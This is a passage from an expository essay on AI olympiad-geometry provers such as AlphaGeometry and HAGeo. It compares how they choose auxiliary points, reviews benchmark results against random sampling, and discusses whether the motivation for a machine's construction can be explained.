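The Newclid program replaces AlphaGeometry's engine and solves several of these problems. It gives a reason for each step, usually by naming the rule behind it. It states the orientation of triangles as a premise and lets the user fix the random choices so that another run uses the same drawing. It also draws a graph of the proof, with arrows from each fact to the facts that depend on it. The graph shows which parts of the argument belong together, which is hard to see in a numbered list.

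More explicit steps don't always make a proof easier to follow. *Newclid* prints the program's solution to Problem 1 of 2008, which has more than a hundred steps. Near the beginning, the program already has the facts that AH is perpendicular to BC and that A₂ lies on BC, but it takes four steps, 11 to 14, to conclude that AH is perpendicular to A₂C, which is the same line as BC. Some of the reasons given are names of functions in the program, such as "why_perp_resolution", which mean nothing to a geometer. This proof is easier to check than AlphaGeometry's, but it is a poor way to learn how to solve the problem.

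A better way to shorten proofs may be to give the engine larger steps. Newclid's developers added six well-known theorems as rules, including Pappus's theorem and Simson's theorem. These didn't help the engine solve any more olympiad problems, but they simplified some of the existing proofs. With another of the six, the theorem about altitudes, the proof of the 2015 problem could have obtained the third altitude directly, and step 23 would have been immediate. However, the default list of rules leaves out all six.

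In HAGeo, Duan and colleagues treat lines and circles as objects in their own right instead of describing everything through points, partly because this is closer to how people state problems. Their sample proof, for Problem 6 of 2008, can therefore include the statement that a line is tangent to a circle, which in a language with only points has to be expressed through a radius and a right angle. The steps are still a list of premises and conclusions without the names of the rules.

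Kuzniak and Vivier eventually got through the 2015 proof by asking Gemini 3, a general language model from Google, to summarise it. To their great surprise, the result was intelligible and well organised. It divided the 110 steps into four phases:

| Steps | What they prove |
|---|---|
| 1–32 | A, B, C and Q lie on a circle, and so do M, O₁, X and Z |
| 33–66 | H, M and O₁ lie on a line |
| 67–100 | Similar triangles give a ratio of lengths |
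| 101–110 | K, O₁ and O₂ lie on a line, because the angles FKO₁ and FKO₂ are equal |

The numbered list lacks such an outline. With it, a reader at step 40 knows that the aim is to show that H, M and O₁ lie on a line, and can skim a repetitive step without worrying about missing something. Kuzniak and Vivier could now connect the first phase with the nine-point circle, which they already knew from their own solution. The outline still doesn't explain why anyone would think of the midpoints of BH and CH.

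A language model can also introduce errors that the deduction engine would not make. Kuzniak and Vivier asked Gemini how AlphaGeometry knew that KY = MY, since step 103 seems to prove again that Y is a midpoint. Gemini answered that the program stores a midpoint as three facts, namely that Y is on the line KM, that the two distances are equal, and that Y lies between K and M. The first two are the premises of step 103. But *Newclid* notes that the engine cannot express that one point lies between two others, so Gemini appears to have made up the third fact. This is harmless here because the third fact follows from the other two. In a rewritten proof, a plausible addition like this could hide or create a gap, so someone would have to compare the new version with the original steps.

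Kuzniak and Vivier recommend that students draw the figure and look for a solution themselves before turning to a machine's proof, then question the machine about particular steps and write up the argument in their own way. Kuzniak and Vivier did much the same with the 2015 problem, finding the solution by inversion before using Gemini to help with AlphaGeometry's solution.

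## Does the trained model choose better than chance or simple rules?

To measure what the language model contributes, Trinh and colleagues kept AlphaGeometry's engine and changed only the source of the added points:

| Source of the points | Problems solved on IMO-AG-30 |
|---|---|
| None (engine alone) | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 15 |
| Hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's trained model | 25 |

The hand-written rules came from Chou and colleagues. To match AlphaGeometry's computing power, Trinh and colleagues ran 250 copies of the program in parallel for an hour and a half, each trying different sets of points that the rules suggested. On a larger and easier collection of 231 problems, the engine solves 198 alone, 213 with the rules, and 228 with the trained model.

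The trained model clearly beats these rules, but a short list of fixed patterns is a weak baseline. The table also has no row for points chosen at random, so it is hard to say how much of the rise from 14 to 25 comes from choosing points well and how much from trying a very large number of them.

### Random points

Duan and colleagues, who built HAGeo, tried adding random points with their own engine. It solves 15 of the 30 problems by itself and about 24 with random constructions. Their December 2025 preprint gives 25, but the version in the proceedings of a 2026 conference gives 24. AlphaGeometry also scores 24 if we exclude its faulty proof of a 2020 problem.

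The way the search works makes this less surprising. In each attempt, HAGeo adds up to six points and then runs the engine once, and the random version appears to do the same. Extra points never remove facts from the closure, so a run succeeds if any subset of the added points is enough for a proof.

The earlier figure has ten points and 1,245 candidates for a new point. A program could draw six candidates at random in each of 2,048 attempts.

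- If the proof needs one particular point, the program is almost certain to draw it. It would miss about once in 20,000 searches.
- If the proof needs a particular pair, the chance of drawing both in the same attempt is about 4%.
- If the proof needs a particular set of three, the chance is about 1 in 8,000.

The real odds are often better, because several points may work, but they can also be worse, because a second point may depend on the first, which makes the list of candidates longer. The calculation suggests that random choice should do well on problems that need one extra point and badly on problems that need several. Many problems in IMO-AG-30 are of the easier kind. Of the eleven problems that AlphaGeometry's model adds to the engine's total, seven need at most two constructions.

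### Points that lie on something extra

HAGeo improves on random choice with a simple test. A new point becomes a candidate if, in the numerical drawing, it lies on a line or circle that its definition doesn't already put it on.

For example, let H be the point where the altitudes of triangle ABC meet, and let W be the midpoint of AH. W lies on the line AH by definition, so that fact doesn't count. But W also lies on the nine-point circle, which passes through the midpoints of the three sides. In the earlier triangle with A = (0, 8), B = (−6, 0) and C = (4, 0), H is (0, 3) and W is (0, 5.5). The squared distance from W to the circle's centre at (−0.5, 2.75) is 0.25 + 7.5625 = 7.8125, the same as for the three midpoints.

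The program can pick W using only this arithmetic, without the theorem about nine points, but the engine must still prove that W is on the circle before a proof can use that fact. W is promising because it is both a midpoint, which gives parallel lines, and a point on the circle, which gives equal angles with the points already there. The midpoint of two arbitrary points usually gives only the parallel lines.

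HAGeo applies the same test to reflections in a point, feet of perpendiculars, and places where three or more lines and circles meet. Duan and colleagues give the example of the reflection of H in the midpoint of BC, which lies on the circle ABC. This is the point P that *Euclid-Omni*'s model added to Problem 3 of 2015. That problem already contains H, the midpoint M and the circle, so HAGeo's list would also include P. An olympiad student knows P from the parallelogram BHCP, but a coordinate check is enough to find it.

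In each attempt, HAGeo lists the candidates, picks one at random, adds it to the figure, and makes a new list. It adds up to six points this way before running the engine. The list includes some purely random constructions, so that the search isn't limited to points with a visible coincidence. With 4,096 attempts per problem, HAGeo solves 28 of the 30 problems. AlphaGeometry's full search allows up to 230,432 candidates per problem.

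### Results by difficulty

With most of IMO-AG-30 rated as fairly easy, Duan and colleagues built a set of 409 olympiad problems with difficulty ratings from 1 to 7. The average rating is 3.47, compared with 2.85 for IMO-AG-30. They ran the random version and HAGeo with 2,048 and then 8,192 attempts per problem:

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random, 2,048 | HAGeo, 2,048 | Random, 8,192 | HAGeo, 8,192 |
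|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 128 | 149 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 69 | 93 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 18 | 36 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 218 | 287 |

The choice of points matters a good deal. The cleanest evidence here is the comparison between random choice and HAGeo, because both use the same engine and the same number of attempts. The engine alone solves 103 of the 409 problems. With 2,048 attempts, adding random points solves 101 more, and adding HAGeo's points solves 160 more. Raising the number of random attempts to 8,192 solves only another 14, which is still well behind HAGeo with 2,048.

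The choice of points matters most for problems of medium difficulty. In the group rated 4 to 5, the engine alone solves 7 problems, adding random points raises this to 13, and HAGeo raises it to 29. This fits the calculation above if harder problems tend to need more added points together. In the two hardest groups, HAGeo's longest search solves only 9 of 65 problems.

AlphaGeometry comes last on this set. It solves fewer problems than random choice in the two easiest groups and the same number in the other three.

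### Two perpendiculars in a problem from 2008

AlphaGeometry didn't solve Problem 6 of the 2008 IMO. AlphaGeometry2 solved it with 13 added points, and HAGeo solved it with two, both of which are feet of perpendiculars.

In HAGeo's version, a circle with centre I lies outside a quadrilateral ABCD and touches the extensions of its sides, AB at T₂, BC at T₃, CD at T₄ and DA at T₁. The diagonal BD cuts the quadrilateral into triangles ABD and BCD, whose incircles have centres I₁ and I₂. The two external common tangents of these incircles meet at X. The task is to prove that X lies on the circle with centre I, which means that IX = IT₁.

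HAGeo adds E, the foot of the perpendicular from I to the line BI₂, and F, the foot of the perpendicular from B to the line IC. I₂ lies on IC because IC bisects the angle between the lines BC and CD. So E and F are the feet of two altitudes of the triangle BII₂.

The printed proof has well over a hundred lines, but we can give its main argument in four steps:

1. The angles BEI and BFI are right angles by construction. The angles BT₂I and BT₃I are right angles too, because a tangent is perpendicular to the radius. So B, I, E, F, T₂ and T₃ all lie on the circle with diameter BI.
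2. Equal angles on this circle and on a few others show that ET₂ is parallel to BI₁.
3. E divides the segment from B to I₂, taken along its line, in the same ratio as X divides the one from I₁ to I₂. This makes EX parallel to BI₁ as well, so E, X and T₂ lie on one line.
4. IT₂ and IT₃ are equal chords of the circle from step 1, so the lines ET₂ and ET₃ make equal angles with EI. The proof also shows that EX = ET₃. So X is the mirror image of T₃ in the line EI, and IX = IT₃.

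Duan and colleagues don't say which of HAGeo's rules supplied E or F. Both points would pass the test for feet of perpendiculars if lines through any two points of the figure count, because F lies on the line T₂T₄ and, by step 3, E lies on the line T₂X. A person with an accurate drawing could also notice that the points fall on these lines.

In this example, a rule simple enough to state in one sentence found two points that serve the same purpose as AlphaGeometry2's 13. One example isn't enough to determine which program generally makes better choices.

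### Does the trained model contribute nothing?

Even if a system that adds random points matches AlphaGeometry on one test and beats it on another, this doesn't show that AlphaGeometry's model contributes nothing, because the two systems differ in much more than how they choose points.

The first difference is speed. On the same machine, AlphaGeometry's engine takes an average of 42.77 seconds per problem in IMO-AG-30, and HAGeo's takes 1.75 seconds. Duan and colleagues limited every run of either engine to 60 seconds. Added points slow an engine down, so AlphaGeometry may often have run out of time even when the figure contained a useful point.

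AlphaGeometry's slowness also forced a smaller search. To fit the hour and a half allowed on 64 processors, Duan and colleagues cut its beam search to 16 beams, 64 candidates per beam and eight rounds. That allows at most 7,232 candidates, about 3% of the original maximum. A cut to 8 beams had already cost AlphaGeometry four problems on IMO-AG-30. (The smaller search affects only the 409 problems. On IMO-AG-30, Duan and colleagues compared HAGeo with the result of AlphaGeometry's full search.)

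The engines may also differ in what they can prove. Unlike AlphaGeometry's engine, HAGeo's allows a point to have a second name. Experiments by Zhu and colleagues show how much the engine matters. They wrote their own version of HAGeo's sampling and ran it on three engines, with 8,192 attempts per problem:

| Engine | IMO-AG-30 | 409 graded problems |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry2 | 25 | 231 |
| Newclid | 23 | 249 |
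| GenesisGeo | 26 | 270 |

They left out five of the 409 problems because AlphaGeometry's language can't express the constructions. The method of choosing points was the same each time, but the best and worst results on the larger set differ by 39 problems. In the experiment by Duan and colleagues, AlphaGeometry and random choice differed by only 27.

AlphaGeometry's score on the graded problems is uncertain too. Zhu and colleagues report 112, while Duan and colleagues found 177. Zhu and colleagues' settings allow a larger search, of up to 33,824 candidates, but they gave each problem one hour on a machine with 64 processors. At 42.77 seconds per run, that allows only about 5,400 runs, so the search may have stopped long before it was complete.

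The random version still draws on human knowledge, because it picks from a list of useful actions that people chose, such as taking a midpoint. AlphaGeometry's data generator does much the same. A point with random coordinates, by contrast, would lie on no line or circle in the figure, so it would be no use to the engine.

### Trained models and rules on the same engine

A fair test would keep the engine, the time limit, the number of runs and the number of points per run the same, and change only where the points come from. None of these studies does this for a trained model and purely random points. The nearest is the work by Zhu and colleagues, who combined GenesisGeo's engine first with HAGeo's sampling and then with their own trained models:

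| Points added to GenesisGeo's engine | IMO-AG-30 | 409 graded problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 103 |
| HAGeo's sampling, 8,192 attempts | 26 | 270 |
| Model trained on text | 28 | 270 |
| Model trained on text and images | 29 | 278 |

The text model solves as many problems as the sampling on the larger set and two more on the smaller one. On the set of 95 IMO problems, both solve 59.

Zhu and colleagues warn that the two search budgets aren't directly comparable. The models' search can run the engine about four times as often, but it adds at most four points, one per round, while each sampled attempt adds six at once. It isn't clear which method this favours. The sampling also uses HAGeo's method, which tests for coincidences, so these results don't show how well purely random points would do on this engine.

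A second comparison combines results from two papers. AlphaGeometry2's engine solves 15 of the IMO-AG-30 problems alone and, in the table above, 25 with HAGeo's sampling. Chervonyi and colleagues report 28 for the same system with a trained model and a single search tree. Their best single-tree setting allows at most 9,248 candidates, close to the 8,192 sampled attempts. The trained model therefore solves three more problems, although the two teams used different hardware and may have run different versions of the engine.

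Trained models also do better than general language models not trained for this task. In the *Euclid-Omni* comparison, which again uses one engine, points from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash raise the score on IMO-AG-30 only from 16 to 17, while points from a model trained on just 100,000 generated examples raise it to 22. So the geometry these two general models had learned from ordinary text was not enough for them to choose good points for an engine.

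A trained model would probably beat purely random choice in a fair test. HAGeo's rules beat random points by a wide margin on HAGeo's engine, and trained models match or slightly beat those rules on two other engines. But this argument is indirect, since a method that does better on one engine may do worse on another. Even if the argument is right, a trained model's advantage over a simple test for coincidences is small. AlphaGeometry's lead of seven problems over hand-written rules is better evidence about those particular rules than about rules in general.

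A trained model could still have learned much the same thing as HAGeo's test. Generated theorems that need an extra point often need one that lies on an extra line or circle, so a model trained to imitate them should tend to propose such points. We can't tell from the solve rates whether this happened, because two programs can solve the same number of problems with quite different points. None of these papers reports how often the points in a trained model's proofs pass HAGeo's test, which would help answer the question.

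### Solving the problems without added points

Some problems that seem to need a construction can be solved by calculation without one. Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method, which turns the figure into polynomials, solved 10 of their 30 problems. Duan and colleagues report that Sinha and colleagues (2024) retested the method and found that it solves 15.

Chervonyi and colleagues also list results from the same work for Wu's method combined with AlphaGeometry. Wu's method solves 21 problems when combined with AlphaGeometry's engine and 27 when combined with the whole system. The engine alone solves 14, so algebra must account for seven of the 16 problems that it can't solve by itself. Wu's method and the engine add no points, but together they solve three more problems than the engine with hand-written construction rules.

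This makes solve rates weaker evidence of geometrical insight. A problem the engine can't solve may still be solvable by routine calculation, without an inspired choice of point.

### Performance in 2026

IMO-AG-30 has become too easy to separate the best programs. AlphaGeometry2 and TongGeometry solve all 30 problems, GenesisGeo solves 29 and HAGeo solves 28. An average IMO gold medallist would solve an estimated 25.9 and an average silver medallist 22.9, based on converting their marks into a number of solved problems.

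On the larger set of 50 IMO problems from 2000 to 2024, AlphaGeometry2 solves 42, AlphaGeometry solves 27, and gold medallists average 40.9. InternGeometry, the language-model agent, solves 44. Six of AlphaGeometry2's eight failures are problems that its language can't express, so better choices of points could help with at most the other two.

ByteDance used Seed-Geometry, a redesign of TongGeometry, at the 2025 IMO. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes how Seed-Geometry adds several composite constructions to the list. One of them finds the point where the two outer tangents of a pair of circles meet, which is the point X in the 2008 problem. Seed-Geometry combines a trained model with this longer list and, according to Zhu and colleagues, solves all 30 problems in IMO-AG-30.

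HAGeo solved the geometry problems from the 2024 and 2025 contests in under 20 seconds each without a trained model. These problems are rated 2.5 and 3.2, in the range where HAGeo does best.

General language models can now solve olympiad geometry problems without a deduction engine. In the comparison by Chervonyi and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 and an early Gemini reasoning model solved none of the 50 problems, but those results are out of date. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a general model had reached gold-medal standard at the IMO by writing proofs in ordinary language, and both models solved that year's geometry problem. Chervonyi and colleagues also found that AlphaGeometry2's language models can write whole proofs in addition to proposing points.

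A model that writes the whole solution can use a method that needs no added points, so its score doesn't reliably show how well it chooses constructions. The general models in *Euclid-Omni*'s comparison are too old to show how well current models would choose points for an engine.

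## Can the reason for a machine's construction be found afterwards?

Test scores can show that a program tends to choose useful points, but they don't explain why a proof uses a particular point. Readers asked for such explanations long before machines wrote proofs, because people also publish proofs containing steps with no apparent motivation.

### Motivated steps

The mathematician George Pólya wrote about this in 1949, in an article called *With, or without, motivation?* His example is Carleman's inequality. For positive numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … with a finite sum,

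a₁ + (a₁a₂)^(1/2) + (a₁a₂a₃)^(1/3) + … < e(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …),

where e is about 2.718. The proof begins with new numbers c₁, c₂, c₃, …, chosen so that the first n of them multiply to (n + 1)ⁿ. The theorem gives no hint of these numbers, but a few lines later they turn out to be exactly what the proof needs.

The choice of the numbers c₁, c₂, c₃, … can be explained. The obvious tool is the rule that a geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average of the same numbers. Used directly, it gives a useless bound, because a₁ appears in every average and its total coefficient is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. The rule gives a close bound only when the numbers are of similar size, but the terms of a series with a finite sum must eventually become small. So it makes sense to multiply later terms by larger factors before averaging. The numbers c₁, c₂, c₃, … are factors of this kind,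 chosen so that the remaining sums are easy.

Pólya wanted readers to see that each step is correct and how it advances the argument. Morris (2019), in *Motivated Proofs*, goes further, calling a proof motivated if and only if mathematicians can identify the task each step is meant to perform and where the step could reasonably have come from. The midpoint in the isosceles triangle meets both conditions, since it creates two triangles to compare and anyone can get it from the symmetry of the figure. Without the explanation about averages, the proof of Carleman's inequality meets only the first condition, because a reader learns what the new numbers are for but still can't see how anyone thought of them.

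Unmotivated steps are common in human mathematics. The mathematician Timothy Gowers complains that papers and even textbooks usually hide the thinking that led to a proof. In *Creating a database of motivated proofs*, he gives the example of a paper by Croot, Lev and Pach whose first lemma uses polynomials in a surprising way. The only preparation is a remark in the introduction that the paper uses "the polynomial method". Ellenberg and Gijswijt later used the idea to solve a well-known problem about sets of points with no three in a line.

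AlphaGeometry's solution to Problem 3 of the 2015 IMO introduces a midpoint about a hundred steps before using it. This is an extreme case of a common habit in human proofs, many of which also introduce constructions without explaining why. A fair comparison would therefore be between machine constructions and those in the proofs people actually publish.

### Gowers's rule against rabbits

Gowers wants to make the idea of a motivated proof precise enough for a computer. He announced the project in April 2022 with a 54-page manifesto, according to *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto* (2022). He aims to find a finite list of types of moves that can generate every proof people would judge to be motivated, and no proof that pulls "a rabbit out of a hat".

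We can validly prove that an object with some property exists by naming any object and checking that it has the property. Gowers (2022), in *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?*, counts this as a rabbit if the object is not in any sense "present" in the current state of the problem. An auxiliary point can easily fail this test, because the deduction engine will accept any point that it can construct, whether or not anything in the problem suggested it.

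The rule allows new objects, but the solver has to generate them by standard moves. One such move is to continue the proof with the object left undecided, note which properties would help, and then look for an object that has them. Another is to try the simplest or most extreme case. Gowers's team is building a web platform to enforce the rule. Users can select expressions, click buttons and choose from short menus, but they can't type in a formula. The initial target was about 1,000 proofs within two years. In March 2026, *Towards a database of motivated proofs* (Gowers, 2026) described a working prototype that still lacked many necessary features.

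Obviousness is hard to define, so as a rule of thumb Gowers counts a known result as obvious in some context if ChatGPT suggests it among its first ideas, given a prompt that doesn't give the answer away. ChatGPT learned largely from text that people wrote, so its first ideas are some guide to what people find familiar. AlphaGeometry2's own model was trained on random figures, so its rankings reflect what is usual in theorems about such figures, which may not be familiar to people. Even by the model's own ranking, most of the successful points are not obvious, since its single most probable output was rarely enough for a proof.

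Gowers calls the alternative to motivated search "guess and check". A person who guesses wrong usually looks at why the guess failed and adjusts it. The original AlphaGeometry does this only in a very limited way, because the engine never passes its deductions from a failed point to the model.

### What does the point do?

The easiest thing to find out about a construction is how the finished proof uses it. Each step lists its premises, so we can trace forward from the construction until we reach a fact that mentions only points from the original problem. In the 2015 solution, for example, the proof uses the midpoints X and Z, together with the nine-point circle, to show that M lies on the line HQ.

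We can also remove the added point and run the engine again. If the engine no longer reaches the goal, the point was necessary for that engine, given the other points in the figure. Pruning already includes this test, but it only shows whether the engine reaches the goal. We learn more by comparing the deduction closures with and without the added point, because some facts about the original points will appear only in the closure with it.

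AlphaGeometry2 already makes this kind of comparison when it selects facts for its search trees to share. Chervonyi and colleagues call a fact about the original problem "interesting" if the engine can't find it without a particular added point. Listing these facts beside each construction would also help a reader. The list would often be long, but the links in the proof could narrow it to the facts that matter.

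Neither method requires knowledge of the language model. Chervonyi and colleagues released the Python version of their engine with 27 translated IMO problems and their solutions, so other people can run these tests.

The removal test can mislead when one point is needed only to define another, like K in Problem 1 of 2004.

### Why might a person have tried it?

Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO is a good case for this question because AlphaGeometry2 adds only one point. Let ABC be a triangle with AB < AC < BC and incentre I. X is the point on BC, different from C, for which the line through X parallel to AC touches the incircle. Y is the point on BC, different from B, for which the line through Y parallel to AB touches the incircle. The line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P. K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The task is to prove that the angles KIL and YPX add up to 180 degrees.

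AlphaGeometry2 adds the point E on the line BI so that angle AEB is 90 degrees. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the program solved the problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translated statement. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected that year's problems, gave the solution full marks.

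It helps to split the goal in two. The line AI divides the angle KIL into AIK and AIL. In the triangle PXY, the angles at X and Y add up to 180 degrees minus the angle YPX. So it is enough to prove that AIL = CXP and AIK = BYP. (Chervonyi and colleagues print CPX instead of CXP, but the similar triangles they list give CXP.)

The point E has a property that its definition doesn't mention:

1. The triangle AEB has a right angle at E, and L is the midpoint of its longest side. The midpoint of the longest side of a right-angled triangle is equally far from all three corners, so LE = LA = LB.
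2. Since LE = LB, the angles LEB and LBE are equal. BI bisects the angle at B, so LBE = EBC. Therefore LEB = EBC, and LE is parallel to BC.
3. The line through L parallel to BC also passes through K, by the midpoint rule. So E lies on the line KL, the midline of the triangle.

For example, let AB = 13, AC = 14 and BC = 15, with B = (0, 0), C = (15, 0) and A = (6.6, 11.2). Then I = (7, 4), L = (3.3, 5.6), K = (10.8, 5.6) and E = (9.8, 5.6). L, K and E are at the same height, and LE and LB are both 6.5.

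We can now prove that AIL = CXP:

4. Since LE is parallel to BC, the angle ALE equals the angle of the triangle at B. The angle IPC is the same size, because P and B are on the circle through A and C. Also LA = LE, and PI = PC by the "Fact 5" that Chen uses so often. So ALE and IPC are similar isosceles triangles, and AL : AE = PC : IC.
5. The angle AIE is half the angle at A plus half the angle at B. AEI is a right-angled triangle, so its angle at A is half the angle at C. The triangle CIX has this angle too, at C, and it has a right angle at I, because CI and XI bisect two angles that add up to 180 degrees. So AEI and CIX are similar, and AE : AI = IC : CX.
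6. Multiplying the two ratios gives AL : AI = PC : CX. The angles LAI and PCX are both half the angle at A, so the triangles ALI and CPX are similar, and AIL = CXP.

A person could prove AIK = BYP in the same way, using the foot of the perpendicular from A to CI. AlphaGeometry2 doesn't add this matching point and instead finishes with further ratios, some of them from the similar triangles ABE and YBI.

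Google DeepMind says that E "helps give purpose to the midpoint L of AB", and mentions two pairs of similar triangles, ABE and YBI, and ALE and IPC. Step 4 supports this, since the proof brings in L through the triangle ALE. But this only explains what E does once it has been drawn, and a contestant who hasn't yet thought of E needs some other reason to draw it.

Such reasons exist. Chervonyi and colleagues point out that a midpoint and an incentre are usually hard to use together, because the angle KIL can't be worked out from the angles of ABC. A solver could take a point E on BI, to keep the incentre involved, leave its position undecided, and ask which position would make L useful. One option is to choose E so that LE = LB. This puts E on the circle centred at L with diameter AB, so angle AEB is a right angle.

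One can also find E by symmetry. BI is the line of symmetry between BA and BC, so the mirror image of A in BI lies on BC. E is halfway between A and its mirror image, and L is halfway between A and B, so LE is parallel to BC by the midpoint rule.

Trained students may not need either argument, because E lying on the midline is part of a standard olympiad result, often called the Iran lemma. By the same lemma, E also lies on the line through the points where the incircle touches BC and CA. In the example, these points are (7, 0) and (10.2, 6.4), and the line through them passes through E at (9.8, 5.6). Someone who knows the lemma has good reason to draw E when a problem includes an incentre and two midpoints.

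### A more natural point for the same problem

Chervonyi and colleagues say that a contestant would typically solve this problem with trigonometry, complex numbers or another method of calculation. There is also a short classical proof that adds a single point, which is easier to motivate than E.

The line through X parallel to AC touches the incircle on the side opposite AC, so a half-turn about I swaps these two tangents. It also swaps AB and the tangent through Y. The tangents through X and Y therefore meet at A′, the image of A under the half-turn. Constructing A′ is hardly surprising, since it is the intersection of two lines already in the problem statement.

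Since I is the midpoint of AA′, the midpoint rule makes IK parallel to A′C and IL parallel to A′B. The rest is a short chase with directed angles. Writing s(AB) again for the direction of the line AB, we have

s(A′P) − s(PC) = s(AB) − s(BC) = s(A′Y) − s(YC),

so A′, P, C and Y lie on a circle. In the same way, A′, P, B and X lie on a circle. These two circles give

s(PX) − s(PA′) = s(BC) − s(BA′) and s(PA′) − s(PY) = s(CA′) − s(BC).

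Adding the two equations gives

s(PX) − s(PY) = s(CA′) − s(BA′) = s(IK) − s(IL),

which is the claim in directed angles. In the example, the angle KIL is about 133.8 degrees and the angle YPX is about 46.2.

So a person has good reasons to try E and perhaps better ones to try A′, but none of them explains why AlphaGeometry2 added E instead. It may never have tried A′, or one of its searches may have reached E first.

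### What in the network produced it?

To explain fully why the model proposed E, we would have to examine the model and identify which parts of its input made the symbols for E likely, and what the network computed between that input and its output.

Chervonyi and colleagues measure how the number of solved problems changes with training, search size and sampling randomness, but they don't examine what inside the network leads it to propose a point. Outsiders can't easily study this in AlphaGeometry2, because Google DeepMind hasn't released the code for training the models and running the full search. The original AlphaGeometry would be easier to study, since other teams have already run its model.

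The simplest experiment would be to remove L from the problem. If the model proposes E because L would otherwise go unused, E should then become less likely. This test requires only the model's probabilities. A harder experiment would be to examine the numbers inside the network while it reads the problem. Researchers could train a small classifier to predict from these numbers whether, for example, the foot of a perpendicular will lie on a midline. If the classifier succeeded, that would show that the network holds this information, but not that it uses it. To test whether it does, researchers would have to alter the numbers and see whether the model still proposes the same points.

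Without such experiments, a reason found afterwards may correctly explain why the point works but not why the model proposed it. If someone tries the keys on a ring until one opens a door, that key works because its notches fit the lock, but the person may have tried it because it was next on the ring. Similarly, the midline helps explain why E leads to a proof, but that doesn't show that the model proposed E because of the midline. The engine accepts any point that works, so a point in a finished proof will have a mathematical reason for working however the model came to propose it.

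Several properties of E could also explain why it was constructed. It is the vertex of a right angle over AB, the midpoint between A and its mirror image, and the point where BI crosses the midline. We can't tell from the proof whether any of these played a part in the choice. AlphaGeometry2 defined E by the right angle and not by the midline, but this wording is only weak evidence, because in one kind of search tree the program writes the first condition and the model only completes it.

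HAGeo is a useful contrast because its selection process is known. It could choose E because E lies on the line KL in the drawing, so the midline would be part of the cause of that choice. But its test for coincidences doesn't check whether L needs a purpose, so Google DeepMind's explanation would still be wrong about how HAGeo chose the point.

Some programs write out their reasoning, which seems to offer a way to find out why they chose a construction. InternGeometry's agent solved far fewer problems without its written reasoning, so the writing evidently affects what the agent does. But this result is about the reasoning as a whole, and the reason written next to a particular point may still not be why the agent chose it.

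Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013) designed a prover whose explanations would match how it found its solutions. It writes in a human style, and they argued that it could do this only because it closely mirrors how mathematicians think. But a clear explanation in human style is now poor evidence of how a program reached its result. Gemini wrote a well-organised account of AlphaGeometry's proof of the 2015 olympiad problem for Kuzniak and Vivier, although it had no part in finding the proof.

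The philosophers Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris argue in *Plans and Planning in Mathematical Proofs* (2019) that a proof inherits a plan from the people who produced it. In *Understanding in Mathematics* (2023), they describe understanding a proof as rationally reconstructing that plan. We can do something similar for the 2024 solution, whose plan would be to use E to connect L with P and then compare ratios. But the search procedure, which adds points and runs the engine, contains no such plan, and nobody has shown whether the network represents anything like one when it proposes points. Our reconstruction may be only a plan that the proof could have had.

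Morris's definition of a motivated proof allows for this, because it concerns where a step *could* reasonably have come from. E can meet that condition even if the model arrived at it quite differently. Similarly, for his database, Gowers decided against collecting people's own accounts of how they found their proofs, partly because such accounts can be too much about the person and too little about why the proof was possible to discover. He also doubts that people remember. He writes that it can be hard to say where an idea came from even a few seconds after having it, and compares this to forgetting a dream.

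People's explanations of their own constructions may also be wrong about how they found them. A program's search is easier to check in one respect, because its developers can record every point the model proposes and the probability it assigns to each. But for Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO, Chervonyi and colleagues don't report how highly the model ranked E or how many other points the program tried first.

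## Does it matter if nobody can say why a step was taken?

People can explain why point E works in Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO, but nobody knows why AlphaGeometry2 proposed it. Whether this is a defect depends on what proofs are for, and mathematicians and philosophers disagree about that.

### Trusting only the checker

On one view, where a step came from has no bearing on the proof. The base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal whether the midpoint D came from insight, a trained model or a random number generator. A proof only has to show that D exists and that the conclusion follows once D is in the figure. The conclusion doesn't mention D, so we can then erase D and keep the theorem.

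This view is most attractive when a computer checks the whole proof. Proof assistants such as Lean have a small core program, the kernel, that accepts or rejects each step. Anyone who trusts the kernel can accept a proof that passes, even if they don't trust its source.

A widespread philosophical position, the Standard View, supports part of this. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) describes it as the view that an ordinary proof is correct if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal derivation. This view is only about correctness, so people who hold it may still care about reasons. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), he argues that if mathematics is valuable for discovering truths, whether or not we can understand them, we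 should welcome AI that generates and confirms useful ones.

The argument only works if the checking is complete. AlphaGeometry's proofs don't go through a kernel like Lean's, and its proof of a 2020 problem contained an invalid step. When people check a proof, knowing the reasons for its steps helps them find mistakes. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, points out that a formal derivation can be extremely long and that a single error invalidates it, so people must gain their confidence in proofs some other way, which he says is by understanding them. A reader who doesn't know why a midpoint was constructed has one less way to notice a mistake in a later step. Once a kernel has checked the whole proof, readers no longer need an explanation for this purpose.

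Weatherall and Wolfson object that even complete checking leaves out most of what makes a proof valuable. They use a thought experiment by the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who in 1999 imagined an oracle that could determine whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought the oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent new methods and concepts while looking for proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that generating correct proofs is not, in itself, a contribution to mathematics.

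For olympiad geometry, Wu's method is already close to Rav's oracle. Its algebra often takes too long, which is a practical reason to build provers that add points. But Trinh and colleagues also present readable proofs as an advantage of their system, which would make little sense if people only wanted to know whether a theorem is true.

### Proofs as a way to understand

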